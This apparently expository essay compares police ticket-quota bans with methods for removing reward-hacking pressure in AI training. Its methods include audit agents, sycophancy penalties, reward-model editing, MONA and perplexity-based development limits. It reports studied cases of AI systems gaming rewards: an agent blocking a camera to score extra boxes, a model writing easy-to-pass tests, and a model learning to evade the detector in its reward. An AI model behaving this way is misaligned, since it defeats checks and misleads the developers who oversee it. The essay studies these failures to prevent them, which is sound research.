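| Ordinary chat and many automatically written texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |

Extra tools sometimes made the agent worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it might neglect a tool, mistake noise for evidence, or fail to draw the right conclusion from good evidence.

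Success also depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The best tools helped much less with models that had learned from examples of it. Reinforcement learning also works on examples of behaviour, so the lower rates are probably a better guide to habits that a reward produces by accident. However, models usually haven't been trained to conceal such accidental habits.

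In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. An agent with this add-on succeeded on 59% of AuditBench audits, compared with 53% for the next-best method in their tests. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues had already reported 58.0% for another tool.

With the add-on, a copy of Marks and colleagues' model reported 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, up from 2 without it. But it never reported trying to score well with reward models, which was the reason for all of them. An audit like this can show a developer that a model recommends chocolate in every recipe without showing why. To find the reason, the developer would still have to test the reward with edits and reruns.

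All 56 AuditBench models had something to find, so these rates don't show how often an agent would report a problem in a clean model. The agent also makes ten guesses per audit, so the developer has to rule out at least nine wrong ones.

### What police researchers can't repeat

Most of these tests have a rough counterpart in policing.

| Test of an AI reward | Closest police counterpart | Main obstacle in policing |
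|---|---|---|
| Paired edits | Ask lieutenants to choose between invented personnel files that differ only in ticket counts | Lieutenants may guess the purpose |
| Reward gap | Compare the ticket counts of officers who did and didn't win promotion | Officers who write more tickets may differ in other ways |
| Search of preference data | Search past evaluations for whatever predicts a good grade | Supervisors may not write down their real reasons |
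| Causal diagram | Trace who sees the count and what they can decide | Informal channels appear in no document |
| Tracking during training | Follow an officer's tickets as a promotion decision approaches | Assignments and traffic change too |
| Reruns with one part changed | Compare states with and without a ban | Each state has only one history |
| Planted shortcuts | Give officers an easy chance to pad their counts | Officers warn one another |
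| Reward inference | Infer a quota from month-end ticketing or hit rates | Different quotas predict different patterns |
| Blind audit | Send in outside investigators | Nobody plants a secret quota to see if they find it |

AI developers' greatest advantage over Edwards and Rushin is that they can rerun training. Edwards and Rushin had four changes in the law to study, and could only estimate what would have happened in Illinois without its ban. A developer can restore the exact parameters from before a change, then train with and without it on the same prompts. A developer can also run a real placebo by training with shuffled rewards, whereas Edwards and Rushin's placebo test applied 500 invented bans to old data.

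The advantage shrinks for the largest models, because few companies would repeat a training run that costs many millions of dollars to study flattery. They can repeat a short final stage of training, or use a smaller model and hope that the result carries over. It may not. Azarbal and colleagues found that the same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1. A rerun also can't return live users to their earlier state, so if a reward depends on their ratings, the rerun has to use old ratings or a model that predicts new ones.

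### Telling the four results apart

To judge whether a change to the reward worked, a developer should train from the same base policy several times each with the old reward, the new reward and a shuffled reward. The shuffled runs show how much the behaviour grows when the reward is unrelated to it. In the table below, a behaviour "rises" only if it becomes more common than in those runs.

The developer also needs an independent check, such as people reading a random sample of answers, because training may teach the model to evade the detector used in the reward instead of avoiding the behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used six toy environments in which a monitor caught only some hacks, and penalties failed to suppress the ones it missed. The researchers had tuned the environments to produce this failure, so the results show that it can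 happen but not how often. Pressure like this is "hidden" in Krueger and colleagues' sense, meaning hidden from the developer but not from the learner.

Answer quality needs its own measure. If the behaviour stops rising and nothing else takes its place, but the answers get worse, the correction was too strong or removed something useful. "No change" in the last column covers only the behaviours that somebody tracked. One reward can also fit two rows, for instance if half of the flattery takes forms the detector misses and overconfidence replaces the rest.

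| Result of the change | Behaviour under the old reward | Under the new reward, by the usual detector | Under the new reward, by an independent check | Other unwanted behaviours under the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure removed | Rises | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise | No change |
| Pressure hidden | Rises | Doesn't rise, or falls | Still rises | No change |
| Pressure displaced | Rises | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise | At least one rises |
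| No pressure to begin with | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise | No change |

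## Removing the pressure instead of the name

If a test shows that pressure remains after a ban, the remedy is to change the consequences attached to the count or score. Researchers have evaluated few ways to do this in institutions and have tested the AI versions mostly in small experiments.

### Taking the count out of evaluations

New Jersey's 2021 bill barred departments from using ticket and arrest counts in an officer's overall evaluation and from posting them to make officers compete. The first rule weakens the career motive to write tickets, and the second ends the public competition. Both rules apply even if nobody has specified a quota.

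The rules can fail because supervisors still see the count. A sergeant who knows that an officer wrote sixteen tickets can't forget it when deciding whether that officer is "proactive". A department could have a records clerk check tickets for errors, so that whoever grades the officer never sees the total. The sergeant would then have to judge the officer's work from footage and calls answered, which takes longer. The bill may also not cover favours that supervisors can grant without an evaluation, such as the vacation and meal times that New Jersey officers complained about.

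Nobody seems to have published a study of the new rules. Comparing tickets before and after 2021 would be unreliable because the pandemic changed how much people drove. A better study might compare officers about to face a promotion decision with similar officers who have just had one. If ticket counts no longer matter, both groups should write about the same number.

### Outside enforcement, and disclosure instead of a ban

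An outside enforcer makes it riskier to reward a forbidden count. The expected cost of breaking a rule is the chance of discovery times the penalty, so an employer with a one in ten chance of getting Minnesota's $4,200 fine faces an expected cost of $420. The enforcement section of Ohio's law sets no fine, so a department loses little even if it is certain to be caught. The best evidence for outside audits comes from the tax agency, because audits there found violations that managers' own certifications had missed. Ohio's system is barely a year old and has no published evaluation.

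California and Minnesota chose to make warehouses disclose their quotas. A Californian warehouse has to show that it put its quota in writing, so a missing document counts against the employer, whereas a police officer in New York has to prove that a quota existed.

Disclosure makes sense when some level of the target is legitimate. A warehouse has good reasons to want a certain speed, but a speed that leaves no time to use the toilet harms workers. Once the required speed is public, workers and inspectors can challenge it. A prohibition suits ticket quotas better, because the right number of tickets depends on how people drive that month and can't be set in advance. If a department published a quota of fifteen, officers would know what was expected of them, but drivers would still get pointless tickets.

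Employers can also avoid disclosure by comparing workers with one another, a method Amazon says it uses. One proposal is a stricter law that would require employers to publish the speed below which they disciplined workers last month. Nobody seems to have evaluated even the existing disclosure laws.

### Rewarding quality instead of volume

A department could keep measuring its officers but credit them for the quality of their stops rather than the number. The obvious measure is the hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband, but it creates a new problem. Suppose an officer could search four cars whose chances of containing contraband are 90%, 40%, 25% and 5%.

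| What earns credit | Cars searched | Expected finds | Expected searches that find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each search | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Each find | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| The hit rate | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One point per find, minus 0.2 per search | 3 | 1.55 | 1.45 |

An officer graded on the hit rate does best by searching only the surest car and then stopping. Charging for each search avoids this. If a find earns *v* points and a search costs *c*, a search with a chance *p* of success is worth making when *pv* is greater than *c*, or

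*p* > *c*/*v*

With the numbers in the table, the officer should search any car where the chance of finding something is above 20%. The department would have to decide how much an innocent driver's lost half hour is worth, a decision it can avoid if it only counts searches. Officers could also raise their scores by not reporting searches that found nothing, so the department would need to check reports against camera footage. Paying or promoting officers by a score like this is only an idea so far.

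### Subtracting the link between agreement and reward

In AI training, a developer can calculate the penalty that cancels the pressure towards a behaviour. Shapira and colleagues do this for agreement with a user's false belief. In their formula, agreement becomes more common whenever M₁, the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers, is larger than M₀, the same average among the rest. Subtracting λ points from every agreeing answer multiplies M₁ by e^(−βλ), so agreement stays at its original share when

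M₁ × e^(−βλ) = M₀

λ = (1/β) × log(M₁/M₀)

If M₁ is already smaller than M₀, no penalty is needed. Among policies that don't increase agreement, the corrected policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one the uncorrected reward would have produced, so the model keeps as much as possible of what else it learned.

When every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points more than every correction, the required penalty is 0.5 at any optimization strength β. Usually the penalty depends on β. In the earlier example, where a few corrections score very high, it is 0.83 at β = 1, 0.19 at β = 2 and zero at β = 4. If the few high-scoring answers were agreeing ones instead, the penalty would have to grow with β, and one calculated for weak optimization would be too small for stronger optimization.

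Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty keeps the rate of agreement steady only on average. Suppose the base policy agrees half the time, and agreeing adds 0.8 points to the reward on medical questions and 0.2 on history questions. With equal numbers of each, the right single penalty is 0.5. At β = 4, agreement then rises to 77% on the medical questions and falls to 23% on the history questions, while the average stays at 50%.

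The correction also keeps any sycophancy the base policy had. It requires some way to know that the user is wrong, and a detector without consistent blind spots that recognises agreement even when an answer only implies it by omission.

Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their exact correction in a full training run. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who in 2024 reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. That result supports the general approach, but not the claim that this penalty requires the smallest tradeoff.

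### Editing the reward model

Instead of adding a penalty, a developer can change the reward model itself. Many reward models turn an answer into a long list of numbers *h*, then multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results to get the score. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit only those final weights:

1. They collect pairs of answers, one good and one with a planted flaw such as a fake authority or a missing caveat.
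2. They keep the pairs in which the reward model wrongly scored the flawed answer higher.
3. For each kind of flaw, they average the difference in *h* between the flawed and the good answers. This gives a direction that the reward model mistakes for quality.
4. They subtract from the weights α times the part that lies along these directions.

The edit multiplies the average score gap in those pairs by 1 − α. If flawed answers had scored 0.4 points higher on average, α = 1 would bring the gap to zero and α = 1.25 would make it −0.1.

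The method needs no retraining and few examples. For the law and policy questions, lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, and an AI model rewrote each one to add a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. Liu and colleagues used 20% of these pairs to find the directions and 70% for testing. They edited eight reward models, each for its three or four worst kinds of flaw. On those flaws, the models preferred the good answer 62% of the time before editing and 86% after, as calculated from the results table, although the paper's text gives the improvement as 21.1 points. The better of two attempts at ordinary retraining reached 70%.

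The edits raised some scores but lowered others. On the hard part of another benchmark, one edited model's accuracy on chat rose from 32% to 64%, but its accuracy on maths fell from 36% to 29%. Another lost 7 points on code. For all eight models, the best α was above 1 (between 1.1 and 2.5), so the edited models penalize the unwanted features on average instead of ignoring them. A model trained with a reward that penalizes missing caveats might start adding needless ones.

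These results compare scores on fixed pairs of answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* proved that such comparisons can't determine how a correction will work in training, so a developer would still have to train a model on the edited reward and see how the model behaves.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a flawed reward written by hand. In one simulation, the reward is the average speed of traffic on a motorway, and self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramp so that nobody can join and slow the others down.

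The method trains a policy on the flawed reward, then has people compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers. It uses these comparisons to learn a correction to add to the original reward, retrains the policy and repeats. Suppose blocking the ramp earns 10 points and normal driving earns 6, but people prefer normal driving. The correction could add 5 points to normal driving or take 5 from blocking. The method favours taking points from blocking, because the reference policy also makes mistakes, and raising its score would reward them. Where the original reward already agrees with people's choices, the method is designed to leave it unchanged.

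Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on traffic, insulin doses for diabetes, pandemic lockdowns and a toy game about watering tomatoes, with three training runs per method. The repaired rewards produced better behaviour than the reference policy in all four. They also matched or beat every alternative the researchers tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and usually needed fewer comparisons.

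But the comparisons came from a simulated judge who knew the true goal and made only random errors. Real people may share a bias, and the repair would then build it into the reward, just as raters who like flattery would approve of a flattering model. In the insulin task, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse. A repair removes the hacks the policy has already found, so stronger training may need another round of comparisons.

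### Cutting the route from behaviour to reward

A developer may not need to detect an unwanted behaviour if training no longer rewards it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the fix for the recommender that gained clicks by polarising its users. The designer first chooses what the system shouldn't use as a means of raising its score, here the user's opinions. The designer then decides what those opinions would have been under some harmless default, and scores each post as if the user held them. Farquhar et al. prove that a system trained on this score has no incentive to control the user's opinions.

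The system can still change users' opinions by accident. Suppose a third kind of post gets a click from 55% of moderate users and also makes them extreme. The calm post gets only 50%, so the system will show the third kind, even though the polarization doesn't count in the post's favor. The method therefore works best for things that stay safe unless somebody tries to change them. It also reduces clicks and needs a causal model good enough to predict what a user with unchanged opinions would have done.

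Similarly, if a police records clerk keeps an officer's ticket count from the sergeant, the officer can still write pointless tickets, but those tickets can't affect the officer's evaluation.

Other hacks take several steps, and a developer can stop rewarding the early steps for what they make possible later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) do this in *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and all the later rewards it leads to. MONA credits it only with the immediate reward and an overseer's judgement, made at the time, of how useful the action looks for the future:

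ordinary credit = reward now + later rewards

MONA credit = reward now + overseer's approval now

In one experiment with MONA, an agent in a simple grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. It is meant to push in only one, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent with ordinary training learned to block the camera with one box so that it could deliver more. The agent trained with MONA delivered one box as intended, because blocking the camera earned it no credit for the extra boxes that would follow, and the overseer had no reason to approve of it.

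In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA avoided this by rewarding the model for how good its tests looked to the overseer, regardless of how the program performed afterwards.

MONA's drawback is that the model can't learn a good long-term plan unless the overseer recognises it as good. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering the user in one reply. And selection can bring back the long-term incentive, as it did for Krueger and colleagues' learners. If a developer trains ten models with MONA and then releases whichever earns the most over the long run, the developer is rewarding later results again.

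### A limit on one measure of AI capability

Any of these changes can move pressure to something that nobody corrected. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether a limit on AI development would do the same.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed measuring progress by perplexity, meaning how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. If a model gives the correct next fragment of text a probability *p*, its loss on that fragment is −log *p*. The pretraining loss is the average of this over a large text, and perplexity is e raised to that average, so lower values mean better predictions. Under the proposal, as quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to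 cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, two other OpenAI leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the data but listed three drawbacks of basing limits on the loss. The most basic is that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan gave for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

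| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also predicted that if labs could not lower the loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

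A lab divides its staff and computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning so that adding a little more to either would help about equally. Once a limit makes further pretraining useless, those resources would do more for reinforcement learning, so the lab has reason to move them there. Suppose progress from each stage grows with the square root of the effort, and a lab has been splitting its effort evenly. The limit at first cuts progress by half. When the lab moves all its effort to reinforcement learning, that stage speeds up by a factor of √2, and total progress recovers to 71% of the old rate.

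Kaplan's figures show that capability can rise without any change in the loss. They don't show that a limit would make it rise faster, because the labs trained those models without one. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a baseline for checking whether a limit has that effect. In 19 reasoning models with public parameters, the capability score rose by 6.9 points a year at a given perplexity, 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall (margin of error 35% to 75%).

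If no one shifted towards reinforcement learning, a limit would therefore leave about half of the progress in place. Kaplan's prediction implies that the 6.9 points would rise after a limit took effect, to about 9.8 in the square-root example. If they stayed near 6.9, the limit would not have restricted reinforcement learning, but it would not have driven anyone towards it either. They could fall if reinforcement learning needs ever better pretrained models to keep working. Ivanov doubts that the open models are a reliable guide to what closed labs would do under a limit.

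In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support a limit on perplexity, because slowing one source of progress is better than slowing none, and developers could add other limits later. They worry more that labs would keep finding better pretraining methods they weren't allowed to use at full scale, so progress could jump if the limit ended or someone broke it.

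The measure is also easy to distort. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable the model is. Labs also cut text into fragments differently. If two models have the same total loss of 1,200 on a text, the average loss per fragment is 0.92 for one that cuts it into 1,300 fragments and 0.71 for one that cuts it into 1,700. Davidmanheim points out that this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fix the comparison with a shared dataset but would still need auditors to catch deliberate distortion.

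Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would leave developers fewer ways to shift effort unnoticed, but would require them to let auditors into their labs. The prediction is reasonable, but nobody can check it until developers adopt a limit.

### When banning the name is enough

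Sometimes a count has consequences only because of the stated target. If a department assigns shifts by seniority, promotes by written exam and never circulates ticket counts, banning quotas removes the pressure on officers to meet a number. A ban can also work if a sergeant asked for fifteen tickets only because headquarters required it.

A ban may also be enough if the harm comes from the cut-off itself. Suppose officers get a $300 overtime shift if they write at least fifteen tickets in a month. On the last night, an officer with fourteen can gain $300 by writing one more. If the sergeant instead gives about $10 more in overtime for each extra ticket, some pressure remains, but the officer has much less reason to invent a violation that night.

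Deleting a term from an AI reward, such as a bonus for long answers, is enough if longer answers to the same prompt no longer score higher and answers stop growing in repeated training runs. An instruction in the prompt may also be enough for a model that nobody is training further, as Gomez's written policy nearly was for six of eight models. A plain ban is so easy to impose that it is usually worth trying first, provided that somebody measures the results.
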